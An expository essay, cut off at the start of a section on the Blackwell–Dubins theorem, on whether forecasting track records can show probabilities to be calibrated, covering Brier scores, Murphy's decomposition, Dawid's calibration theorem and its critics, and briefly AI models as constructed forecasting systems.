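# Whether a forecasting record can show that an AI system's probabilities are calibrated

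## Probability forecasts, outcomes and calibration

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 30 percent chance of rain in Denver tomorrow. Stallard recounts in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that the United States Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, issued numerical rain probabilities as early as 1920. People and AI systems now put such numbers on elections, court cases and wars. A single outcome is weak evidence about the number, since events with a 30 percent chance do happen. A long list of forecasts is easier to judge. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30 percent of the days for which they announce a 30 percent chance, and the same agreement holds at every other value they use.

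Calibration matters most to people who must act on forecasts from a source they cannot look inside. Someone who knows that events a forecaster rates at 70 percent happen seven times in ten can use that figure to decide whether to carry an umbrella or evacuate. For this, the probabilities must be calibrated, and the user needs some reason to believe they are. With experience, a forecaster sees the outcomes of earlier forecasts before making new ones, and builds up a record that anyone can inspect. Statisticians and philosophers have disputed since the early 1980s how far this can make forecasts calibrated or show that they are.

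### The cycle of forecast and feedback

Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* uses a weather forecaster as its model case. On Monday the forecaster uses everything it knows to state a probability of rain for Tuesday. It then learns whether Tuesday was wet or dry and adds this to what it knows before stating a probability for Wednesday. Learning the outcome is *outcome feedback*. A question whose answer is known is a *settled question*, and the forecaster's *track record* is the list of its past probabilities for settled questions alongside their outcomes.

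Many tests of human judgement give no feedback between questions. A person who gives probabilities about the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR (Dawid's examples) usually answers the whole batch before learning any of the answers, and so can't correct probabilities that run too high during the test. A weather forecaster sees outcomes within days and can notice having said 90 percent too often in time to adjust later forecasts.

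### Calibration on a small record

The table holds 25 invented daily forecasts of rain, grouped by the probability announced.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| All | 25 | 10 | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the *calibration curve*. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, every point lies on the diagonal, where frequency equals forecast. Here the points for 10 and 40 percent lie on the diagonal, but the point for 90 percent lies well below it, because it rained on only 70 percent of the days given that forecast. Dawid's definition applies to an idealised endless sequence of forecasts, in which the frequency at each forecast value converges to that value. A real record provides only the frequencies so far, and if the forecaster uses many different values, evaluators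 group those that are close together.

In a large real example, duty forecasters at Stallard's Philadelphia office assigned probabilities of measurable rain at the airport between February 1963 and January 1965. In their 1,462 forecasts for the period 12 to 24 hours ahead, rain fell on 19 percent of the 157 occasions when they said 20 percent, and on 61 percent of the 61 occasions when they said 60 percent. Their largest errors came near the top of the scale, where rain followed 83 percent of the 41 forecasts of 90 percent. Forecasts do not always match outcomes this closely. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts, and rain followed only half of those that gave a probability of 80 percent or more.

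### The Brier score

Brier's paper is better known for the score that now carries his name. For a yes-or-no event, code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the difference between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over all forecasts. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, and a forecaster who says 50 percent every time scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier himself added the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every figure and makes 2 the worst possible score. All the figures below use the single-category form.)

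In the table, the ten forecasts of 10 percent contribute 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.90. The five forecasts of 40 percent contribute 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 1.20, and the ten forecasts of 90 percent contribute 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50. Dividing the total of 4.60 by 25 gives a Brier score of 0.184. More than half of the total comes from the 90 percent group, almost all of it from the three dry days.

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they thought. Suppose that a forecaster holds probability *p* for rain and announces *q*. It expects the score (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

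*S*(*q*) = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², and *S*′(*q*) = −2*p*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 2(*q* − *p*).

The derivative is zero only at *q* = *p*, negative below that point and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecaster announces the probability it believes. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Announcing *q* instead of *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score. For example, a forecaster that believes the probability is 70 percent but announces 90 percent has an expected score of 0.25 instead of 0.21.

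Some plausible alternatives are not proper. If the Brier score averaged the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believed *p* and announced *q* would have an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. This is linear in *q*, so a forecaster who believed 70 percent would do best by announcing 100 percent. A calibration score on its own is not proper either, and over a short record a forecaster can sometimes improve it by hedging.

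### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.184 does not by itself reveal what the forecaster did badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that do. Write *f* for the forecast in a group, *o* for the frequency of the event in that group, *n* for the size of the group, *N* for the number of forecasts in all, and *b* for the *base rate*, the frequency of the event over the whole record. Then

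Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*f* − *o*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The sums run over the groups. The term with (*f* − *o*)² is the *calibration error*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened. The term with (*o* − *b*)² measures *discrimination*, which Murphy called resolution. This is how much the groups differ from one another in how often the event happened. It is subtracted because more discrimination improves the score. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the outcomes, so the forecaster can't change it. It is largest when the event happens half the time.

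The identity follows from the arithmetic of variances. Within one group, the average squared distance of the outcomes from *f* equals their variance, *o*(1 − *o*), plus the squared gap (*f* − *o*)². The average of these variances over the groups is the total variance *b*(1 − *b*) minus the variance of the group frequencies around *b*, and this last variance is the discrimination term. Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that every proper scoring rule can be split in a similar way into calibration error and a remainder, so what follows does not depend on Brier's use of squares.

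For the 25 days, only the 90 percent group contributes to the calibration error, which is 10 × 0.2² / 25 = 0.016. The observed frequencies in the 10 percent and 90 percent groups each differ from the base rate of 0.4 by 0.3, and the middle group's frequency equals it, so discrimination is (10 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.09) / 25 = 0.072. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 0.016 − 0.072 + 0.24 = 0.184, as before.

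There is another way to get these numbers, which *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses as its derivation. The first step is *recalibration*, which replaces each forecast in the record with the observed frequency for its group, so that every 90 percent becomes 70 percent. This lowers the score from 0.184 to 0.168, and the drop of 0.016 is the calibration error. Forecasting the base rate of 40 percent every day would score 0.24. The difference between that and the recalibrated score, 0.072, is the discrimination.

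### Why calibration is not skill

In a city where rain falls on one day in five, a forecaster who says 20 percent every day has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from programmes in the United States that weather forecasters can give rain probabilities reliably, which in meteorology means with good calibration. On calibration alone, however, even the best forecaster could only match the constant 20 percent forecast. Because calibration error is never below zero, a forecaster in that city can score below 0.16 only through discrimination.

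In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a climate where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days, and another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25, where lower is better. Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two jobs, sorting days into bins and labeling each bin with a probability. The constant forecaster puts every day into a single bin and labels it correctly. In a variation, a third forecaster says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days. This forecaster sorts the days perfectly but labels the bins incorrectly, so its entire Brier score of 0.0625 is calibration error. It still scores much better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50 percent.

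Miscalibration is also easier to correct than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always bring forecasts into line with observed frequencies, but cannot improve their resolution. Someone who sees the 75-and-25 forecaster's record can relabel the two bins and have a perfect forecast, but relabelling "50 percent every day" cannot separate the wet days from the dry ones.

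In Philadelphia, Stallard remarked that a forecaster who always gave something near the climatological average would match the observed frequency very well, but that the exercise would serve little purpose. His office's forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead had a Brier score of 0.09, whereas quoting the 20-year average of 22.5 percent every time would have scored about 0.15. Murphy's formula applied to Stallard's counts gives a calibration error below 0.001, so nearly all of the advantage came from separating wet periods from dry ones. The forecasters gave probabilities below 10 percent for 781 of the 1,462 periods, and rain fell in 22 of those 781. For 24 to 36 hours ahead, the observed frequencies still stayed within ten percentage points of the forecasts in every category, but the score worsened to 0.11. With less information, the forecasters gave 90 percent or more only 15 times, compared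 with 59 times at the shorter range.

### Coherence and priors

This arithmetic applies however the forecaster arrives at its numbers, but the theorems about feedback concern only *coherent* forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who update on new facts by conditional probability. The usual argument for coherence uses betting. Suppose someone gives 60 percent to rain tomorrow and 60 percent to no rain, and regards bets at those odds as fair. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents either way. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti made a parallel argument using the squared-error score, and showed that both arguments lead to the same concept of coherence (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*). Whether or not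 it rains, the squared errors of the two forecasts in the example add up to 0.52, while two forecasts of 50 percent would have given 0.50.

A coherent forecaster who predicts rain each day has, at least implicitly, assigned a probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days before seeing the first outcome. This distribution is the forecaster's *prior*, and each daily forecast comes from conditioning it on the outcomes so far. For example, a prior for two days might give 1/3 to rain on both, 1/3 to rain on neither, and 1/6 to each of the two mixed orders. The forecast for the first day is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. If it rains, the forecast for the second day is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, and if it stays dry, 1/3. This example is the two-day case of a general rule that Dawid gives, in which the probability of rain after *r* rainy days out of *n* is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A forecaster following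 this rule who has seen ten rainy days out of ten gives a probability of 11/12 for rain the next day.

Another forecaster might give equal probability to every sequence of a given length, so that each two-day sequence gets 1/4. After ten rainy days, it still gives rain the next day a probability of 1/2, because its prior treats past weather as irrelevant to future weather. It is as coherent as the forecaster that gives 11/12. Coherence requires a forecaster's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but it leaves the choice of prior almost entirely open.

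### Three claims, and Seidenfeld's challenge

The claim that feedback makes a forecaster calibrated may mean one of three things. The first is that the forecaster *expects* to be calibrated, which depends only on its prior and can be checked by calculation. The second is that it *will be* calibrated, which also depends on the outcomes. The third is that *other people can tell* from its track record that it is calibrated, which depends on what else could have produced the same record.

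A forecaster can expect to be calibrated and be wrong. One that gives every sequence of rainy and dry days the same probability says 50 percent every day, so it expects rain on about half of them. In a city where rain falls on one day in five, that expectation will be wrong. A calibrated forecaster can also appear miscalibrated. In the record of 25 days, rain fell on seven of the ten days given a 90 percent chance. That looks like overconfidence, but a forecaster whose 90 percent was exactly right would do that badly or worse about 7 percent of the time.

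The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld (1985) writes in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that "Subject to feedback, calibration in the long run is otiose", meaning that it serves no purpose. He argues that every coherent forecaster is almost sure of its own long-run calibration, so such calibration gives no ground for preferring one coherent forecaster's opinions to another's. His premise is about what forecasters expect of themselves, but a user choosing between two forecasters wants to know which will be calibrated and what their records can prove. The question is whether his conclusion also holds for that choice.

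## Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Seidenfeld's premise, that every coherent forecaster is almost sure of its own long-run calibration, is a theorem. J. W. Pratt proved a special case in an unpublished 1962 Harvard seminar paper, and Dawid published the general result in 1982.

In Pratt's case, a forecaster names its median for the next day's maximum temperature each evening. Whatever the weather has been so far, the forecaster gives probability 1/2 to a maximum above that median. Its probability for any particular sequence of *n* days above and below is therefore (1/2)ⁿ, the same as for *n* tosses of a fair coin. This follows from coherence alone, however little the forecaster knows about temperatures. Because it is sure that a fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run, it must be equally sure that the maximum will exceed its median half the time in the long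 run.

### The theorem

Dawid's version covers forecasts of any value and lets a critic choose the days on which to check them. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it rains on day *i* and 0 if it stays dry. Let *f*ᵢ be the probability of rain that the forecaster announces the day before, by conditioning its prior on everything it knows by then. The critic sets *s*ᵢ = 1 to include day *i* in the test and *s*ᵢ = 0 to leave it out. Dawid calls the selection *admissible* if the critic decides on each day by the day before, using only what the forecaster knows at that time. If *n*ₖ is the number of days selected up to day *k*, the gap between the frequency of rain and the average forecast on those days is

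*G*ₖ = (1/*n*ₖ) Σ *s*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ), summed over days 1 to *k*.

The theorem is that, for every admissible selection, the forecaster's prior gives probability one to the statement that if the selection includes infinitely many days, *G*ₖ tends to zero.

Selecting the days with forecasts very close to 70 percent gives ordinary calibration at 70 percent. The critic could also select Sundays, days that follow rain, or days that follow a run of bad forecasts. The rule excludes any selection that depends on the outcome, since a critic who could pick out the dry days would always find a rain frequency of zero. The forecast event may also change from day to day. If the forecaster states a temperature interval each evening and gives it a 75 percent chance of containing the next day's maximum, it must be certain that, in the long run, 75 percent of its intervals will contain the maximum.

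### The proof

Dawid's proof adapts a standard argument for the law of large numbers, and it uses coherence only at the start.

*The errors have expected value zero.* The forecast error is *y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ. Given what the forecaster knows the day before, the expected value of *y*ᵢ is *f*ᵢ, so the expected error is zero. Multiplying the error by *s*ᵢ keeps the expected value at zero, because the critic has already fixed *s*ᵢ by that day.

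*A weighted sum of the errors is a martingale.* The first selected day has weight 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and *U*ₖ is the sum of the weighted errors up to day *k*. Each weight is known the day before, so each new term has expected value zero given the past. The expected next value of *U* therefore equals its present value, which is the definition of a *martingale*. A standard example is a gambler's total winnings in a series of fair bets.

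*Its variance stays bounded.* Given the past, the variance of an error is *f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ), which is never more than 1/4. Errors on different days are uncorrelated, because each has expected value zero whatever the earlier ones were, so their variances add. The variance of *U*ₖ is then at most

(1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41,

however many days the record contains.

The sum *U* converges to a finite limit with probability one, by the martingale convergence theorem, which applies to any martingale whose variance stays below a fixed bound. If *U* kept swinging between two levels forever, a gambler could profit by repeatedly buying at the lower level and selling at the higher one, which fair bets do not allow.

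*The plain average goes to zero.* Write *x*ⱼ for the error on the *j*th selected day and *T*ⱼ for the weighted sum up to that day, with *T*₀ = 0, so that *x*ⱼ = *j*(*T*ⱼ − *T*ⱼ₋₁). Adding up the first *n* errors and dividing by *n* gives

(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n* = *T*ₙ − (*T*₀ + *T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ₋₁)/*n*.

If the *T*s converge to a limit, their running average converges to the same limit, so the difference on the right goes to zero. This step is Kronecker's lemma. The left-hand side is the gap *G*, so *G* also goes to zero, which completes the proof.

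The same calculation shows roughly how fast the forecaster expects the gap to close. After *n* selected days, the standard deviation of the gap is at most 1/(2√*n*), or 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. The argument uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so the result describes only what the forecaster expects, and a bad forecaster can expect the gap to close just as confidently as a good one.

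### What outcome feedback contributes

Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, thinks the two equally likely, and must give a probability of heads for each of 100 tosses without seeing any of them. The only coherent answer is 50 percent every time. But the coin will land heads either 100 times or never, so the forecaster knows in advance that it will be miscalibrated by 50 percentage points. If it instead sees each toss before forecasting the next, it says 50 percent for the first toss and then, correctly, either 100 percent or 0 percent for the other 99. Its average squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.25 when it can't see the tosses.

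The general condition is in Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. With outcome feedback, a coherent assessor always expects to be calibrated. Without it, and for events that the assessor regards as *exchangeable* (their order makes no difference to the probabilities), the assessor expects calibration if and only if the events seem independent. The variance of the observed frequency shows why. For *n* exchangeable events with probability *p* each, and covariance *c* between any two of them, it is

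*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*c*.

The first part vanishes as *n* grows, but the second tends to *c*. For the two-headed or two-tailed coin, *c* is 1/4, so the standard deviation of the frequency stays at 50 percentage points no matter how many tosses there are. With feedback, the tosses are still just as correlated, but the forecast errors are uncorrelated because the forecaster has already used the information that earlier tosses provide about later ones.

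Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that people who doubt their own calibration will never regard any two events as independent, since the same possibly biased assessor produced both probabilities. For example, someone who learns that they were overconfident about the Eiffel Tower has a reason to be less confident about the freezing point of mercury. Dawid replied that this argument cannot carry over to forecasts with feedback. In that setting, a coherent forecaster has no doubt about its long-run calibration, so a person with Harrison's doubts is incoherent.

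### Late outcomes and infinite sums

Forecasters often have to make new forecasts before they learn the outcomes of earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster predicts the weather a week ahead every day. By the time it forecasts next Monday's weather, it knows this Monday's, so the Monday forecasts form a sequence with full feedback, as do the forecasts for each other day of the week. The theorem applies to each of these seven sequences, provided the critic also selects days a week ahead, and the overall gap is a weighted average of the seven separate gaps. The forecaster can therefore be just as certain that it will eventually be calibrated, although this may take longer because errors in overlapping weeks can be correlated. In the worst case, 700 such forecasts limit the average error no more tightly than 100 forecasts with next-day feedback.

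Any fixed delay works in the same way. If the delay keeps growing but becomes negligible compared with the length of the record, the result still holds, at least in the weaker sense that the probability of a gap above any given size tends to zero. If the delay grows in proportion to the record, the result can fail. For example, tosses might come in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more, each with a fresh coin that is two-headed or two-tailed. The forecaster learns nothing about a batch until it ends, and gives heads a probability of 50 percent throughout. Each batch makes up just over half of the record when it ends, so the overall frequency of heads never settles, and after many batches it is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2025), which tests a forecaster's changing probabilities by betting against them, also adapts its tests to forecasts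 made several steps ahead.

The proof also assumes *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. De Finetti's betting argument establishes this rule only for finitely many events, so a forecaster can be coherent in his sense without the infinite version. Calculations about finite stretches of days still hold without it. For any margin and any small error rate, there is a day after which the forecaster's probability that the gap will exceed the margin at any time in the next thousand days, or the next billion, is below that error rate. Extending this result from finite stretches to all later days requires countable additivity. Without it, a forecaster could treat all sequences of wet and dry days of a given length as equally likely, forecast 50 percent every day, and still give probability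 one to it raining every day from some unspecified day onwards. No finite set of bets would show these probabilities to be contradictory. Dawid believed that dropping the assumption would not change his general conclusion "if suitably interpreted", and the result about finite stretches is one suitable interpretation.

### A rule that feedback does not rescue

The theorem allows a forecaster to be certain of passing a test that it will fail. Dawid's illustration uses his rule of forecasting (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* rainy days out of *n*. The rule comes from a prior that treats the days as tosses of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to take any value. Suppose that each day's weather in fact depends on the day before, with an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. In the long run half the days are wet, so the forecasts settle close to 50 percent.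 The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 days late in the record.

| Previous day | Days | Forecast | Rainy days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 500 | about 50% | 400 | 80% |
| Dry | 500 | about 50% | 100 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | about 50% | 500 | 50% |

This forecaster's calibration curve is perfect, because almost all its forecasts are near 50 percent and it rains on half of those days. But on days that follow rain, its forecasts are off by 30 percentage points. "Days that follow rain" is an admissible selection, so the forecaster initially assigned probability one to no such gap lasting. A million more days of feedback will not close the gap, because the forecaster's prior treats the order of wet and dry days as irrelevant, which prevents it from learning from that order.

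A forecaster with a different prior would learn the pattern. If it allows rain to have one unknown probability after a wet day and another after a dry day, with a uniform prior for each, it applies the same rule separately to the two kinds of day. After the 500 days in the first row, it would give rain after a wet day a probability of (400 + 1)/(500 + 2), or about 80 percent. Its Brier score would approach 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the original rule. Dawid states the general principle that, under mild conditions, forecasts will be calibrated with probability one under the true process if that process belongs to the family of models the forecaster considers, the prior leaves out no part of that family, and the data can identify the right member. To be calibrated in the world, the forecaster therefore needs an assumption about the world that coherence does not supply.

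Dawid also says that ordinary calibration is a poor test of the original model, because the rule (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) passes for any sequence in which the overall frequency of rain settles to a limit. A critic learns more by testing the model on days when it could plausibly be wrong.

### Why recalibration is incoherent

Dawid argues that a coherent forecaster cannot adjust its next forecast to match its past record: "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." In the previous section's record of 25 days, rain fell on only 70 percent of the days given 90 percent, and anyone who saw this would be tempted to announce 70 percent the next time they were inclined to say 90. The usual defence of this adjustment is that 90 percent is the probability before looking at the record and 70 percent the probability after. That would work for a batch of quiz questions answered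 in one go. But a forecaster with feedback has already seen the record when it arrives at 90 percent, so if it is coherent, the 90 percent already takes the three dry days into account.

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove a related result that does not involve feedback. They consider a rule *f* that replaces every probability *p* with *f*(*p*), whatever the event. If exactly one of *n* events must happen and each has probability 1/*n*, their recalibrated probabilities must still add up to one, so *f*(1/*n*) = 1/*n*. The event that one of *k* of them happens therefore keeps its probability of *k*/*n*. Someone with a continuous distribution for some quantity can divide its values into *n* equally likely ranges for every *n*, so the rule must leave every fraction unchanged. A rule that turned every 80 percent into 70 percent, for example, would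 have to turn every 20 percent into 30 percent, and five exclusive events at 20 percent each would add up to 150 percent.

Both results allow for correction in some cases. Kadane and Fischhoff's proof does not apply to a forecaster who overpredicts rain, since a rule that treats rain and dry weather differently can change 80 percent rain and 20 percent dry to 70 and 30. It also does not apply if the original numbers were incoherent, and Kadane and Fischhoff point out that calibration studies rarely check for this. People may be giving answers on a scale that only looks like probability, in which case correcting the answers can make them more useful, as it sometimes does in practice.

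Dawid's objection also applies only to a forecaster that announces a probability other than its own, such as 70 percent when its probability given everything it knows is 90 percent. Any fixed rule that turns the outcomes so far into a probability for tomorrow defines a coherent prior, even if the rule includes a correction for past errors, because multiplying the daily probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of that sequence. A forecaster that used the corrected rule from the start would therefore be coherent. The theorem would then apply to that forecaster too, so it would be certain of being calibrated and might again be wrong. Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the outcomes, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can.

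### Whether such certainty is irrational

Dawid regarded his own theorem as damaging to the theory of coherence. Weather forecasters know that they might turn out to be miscalibrated, and no sensible one would bet everything on being calibrated. Yet coherence requires them to give miscalibration probability zero. Suppose that 80 of the next 100 maximum temperatures exceed the forecaster's medians. Under its prior, the probability of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. The forecaster may respond by raising its medians, but it will still give a probability of exactly 1/2 that the 101st day's maximum exceeds the new median. As Dawid puts it, a coherent forecaster must completely discount the possibility of its own miscalibration, however strong the evidence.

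Dawid connects this with Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that nothing possible should have probability zero. The rule must have exceptions, because a dart thrown at a board hits some exact point even though every exact point had probability zero. Dawid therefore restricts it to events that a reasonable person would not ignore. He includes long-run miscalibration among these because, as far as anyone can judge from finite records, it happens to forecasters often. The rule would then give it a positive probability, but coherence requires the forecaster to give it probability zero.

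In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but rejected this reading of it. Coherence, he wrote, is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, yet Kadane would expect the weather to surprise that person within days. Coherence does not guarantee that a forecaster's beliefs fit the world. Kadane also stressed how much the theorem assumes. To have a full prior, the forecaster must list every event that could bear on the weather, including meteorological theories nobody has yet thought of, decide in advance how it would respond to each, and never forget anything. A forecaster that had done all this could reasonably expect to know, in the infinitely far future, everything about the next day's rain except an irreducible element of chance.

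Kadane then asked which finite run of outcomes ought to persuade the forecaster that it is miscalibrated. No finite run determines the long-run frequency, since 80 excesses in the first 100 days are compatible with a long-run frequency of exactly one half. The forecaster has also already decided how to respond to that run, so why should it change its mind when the run occurs? *The calibration question* similarly proposes that a subjectivist may attribute some bad results to luck, while weighing this against the inadequacy of their own knowledge.

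Kadane is right about limits, but the 80 excesses are still a problem for the forecaster, because its prior gave them a definite, very small probability beforehand. Dawid proposed choosing an event with a tiny prior probability in advance and treating its occurrence as casting doubt on the whole prior, much as a significance test casts doubt on a hypothesis. He conceded that he could find no clear logical principles to govern the details. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, likewise asks Bayesians to let both criteria guide their work. Kadane's remark about elicitation supports Dawid's proposal. If no one can write down a complete prior, then a forecaster's working prior is an approximation, and an extremely improbable record is a good reason to look for a mistake in it.

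A later version of the worry is about all possible records rather than a particular one. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many possible sequences of outcomes. Dawid answered that these sequences are sparse in a natural sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the set on which all computable systems fail. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) uses a standard from topology instead of probability. Two players take turns extending a list of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. A property counts as typical if the second player can guarantee that the endless list has it. Whatever the forecaster, the second player can guarantee miscalibration by adding days that contradict the forecasts, at every turn, until the gap between forecasts and outcomes is large. Belot concludes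 that Bayesians must be certain they will be calibrated even when they know that calibration is rare by this standard.

How troubling this result is depends on how much this sense of "typical" matters. In the same game, the second player can add a huge block of snowy days at one turn and a far larger block of snowless days at the next, and keep alternating so that the frequency of snow swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 100 percent. A typical sequence in this sense therefore has no long-run frequency, and the same is true of a typical sequence of coin tosses. Few people would give up their expectations about coins for that reason. Belot's result does show that the forecaster's certainty comes from its prior, since the set of possible sequences alone provides no support for it.

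Dawid's later view, in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004), makes the original paradox less troubling. He separates an intellectual universe of theories and probabilities from a physical universe of observations. A statement that holds "with probability 1" belongs to the intellectual universe and guarantees nothing about the physical one, but it can be used to test a model. If a probability model gives probability one to calibration on some selection of days, and the forecasts for those days turn out to be uncalibrated, the model has failed and should be rejected. Passing the test does not prove the model true. On this view, a forecaster can compute with its prior as if it were certain and still hold the prior tentatively.

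### Two coherent forecasters and an outside judge

Seidenfeld concludes from the same theorem that long-run calibration cannot rank coherent forecasters. The theorem does imply that a coherent forecaster cannot expect to be miscalibrated, so two such forecasters cannot settle a disagreement by each reporting how calibrated it expects to be. But a third person who has to choose between them need not share either forecaster's expectation about itself.

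In the city where rain falls on one day in five, one forecaster gives every sequence the same probability and says 50 percent each day. Another uses the rule (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). At first, each is certain of its own calibration. After 100 days, 20 of them wet, the first still says 50 percent and the second says 21/102, or about 21 percent. The first forecaster's prior gave exactly 20 wet days a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. The second's gave it 1/101, since a uniform prior on the bias makes every count from 0 to 100 equally likely. By Bayes's theorem, a judge who initially found the two priors equally credible should now favour the second by about 23 million to one. The judge could also simply compare the forecasts with the frequency of rain, and would find the first forecaster wrong by 30 percentage points.

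The point also holds in the limit. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) showed that two sequences of forecasts that both meet its calibration criterion must come to agree. Suppose a judge selects the days on which the first forecaster's probability exceeds the second's by at least 5 percentage points, which can be done before the outcomes are known. If there are infinitely many such days and both forecasters are calibrated on them, both average forecasts must approach the same observed frequency. This is impossible, because the averages always differ by at least 5 points. So if two coherent forecasters keep disagreeing by that much forever, at least one of them is miscalibrated on days that the judge can pick out, even if both were certain they would be calibrated.

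The argument requires both forecasters to be tested on the same selections. A forecaster who says 20 percent every day in that city is calibrated given the information he has, and a rival who uses satellite pictures to separate wet days from dry ones may be calibrated too, though the two disagree indefinitely. The constant forecast fails on the days that the rival rates at 90 percent, but the forecaster who made it could not pick out those days. Dawid therefore treats the correct probabilities as relative to an information base. A judge who sees both sets of forecasts can use one to test the other and so find out which forecaster knows more.

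Seidenfeld's conclusion is more persuasive if the judge is also a coherent forecaster, with a full prior of her own and access to everything the other two announce. By the theorem, she is certain that her own forecasts will be calibrated on the days when she differs from either of them. She must therefore expect any forecaster who persistently disagrees with her to be miscalibrated, so judging others by long-run calibration amounts to judging them by whether they end up agreeing with her. But her future forecasts will depend on the record. If she allows at the start that one of the other forecasters may be well informed, she will compare its forecasts with outcomes and learn from its successes to follow it. The record is useless only to a judge who ruled out that possibility in advance. For any other judge, Seidenfeld's premise is true but his conclusion does not follow, although she will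 only ever have a finite record to go on.

### Forecasting systems that nobody has to believe

Dawid noted that his dilemma does no harm when the forecasts come from a statistical system that people have built, and not from a person. His example is a medical diagnosis program that its builders tune on one set of patients and then apply to new ones. Doctors use such a program tentatively, and modify or discard it when its probabilities clearly conflict with what happens to patients. Nobody regarded the program as infallible, so it is not embarrassing if it gives probability zero to its own failure.

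An AI model that produces probabilities is a constructed system of this kind. If its 90 percent forecasts have proved too high, its developers can lower them without contradicting their own beliefs, and the corrected model is a new forecasting system. But the developers lack even the limited assurance that the theorem gives a coherent forecaster, who expects its errors to average out. A model's ability to produce a number on request does not ensure that its probabilities all come from one prior, or that it conditions on earlier outcomes before giving the next forecast. A model that never receives the outcomes is in the same position as the person forecasting 100 unseen tosses.

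Dawid's remark also depends on how people use the system. Tentative use protects doctors and patients only if outcomes arrive soon, someone compares them with the forecasts, and the errors made in the meantime are bearable. A program that predicts recovery within a week meets these conditions more easily than one that predicts survival over twenty years. Replacing the system also has a drawback, because the record that revealed its faults contains no forecasts from the new one. Dawid acknowledged that a forecaster modified in this way is not guaranteed to be better calibrated than one that stays coherent.

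## When forecasters who see the same outcomes come to agree

A coherent forecaster can be certain of its own calibration and still be wrong, like the one whose prior ignored the order of wet and dry days. Whether its forecasts become correct depends on how its prior relates to the process that produces the outcomes. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found a sufficient condition in 1962, while studying when two forecasters who start from different priors and see the same outcomes will end up with the same probabilities for the future. This convergence is called the *merging of opinions*. If one of the two priors matches the true process, a forecaster who merges with it ends up with the correct probabilities.

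### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let *P* and *Q* be two priors over endless sequences of wet and dry days. *Q* is *absolutely continuous* with respect to *P* if every event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*. Events with positive probability under *P* may still have probability zero under *Q*.

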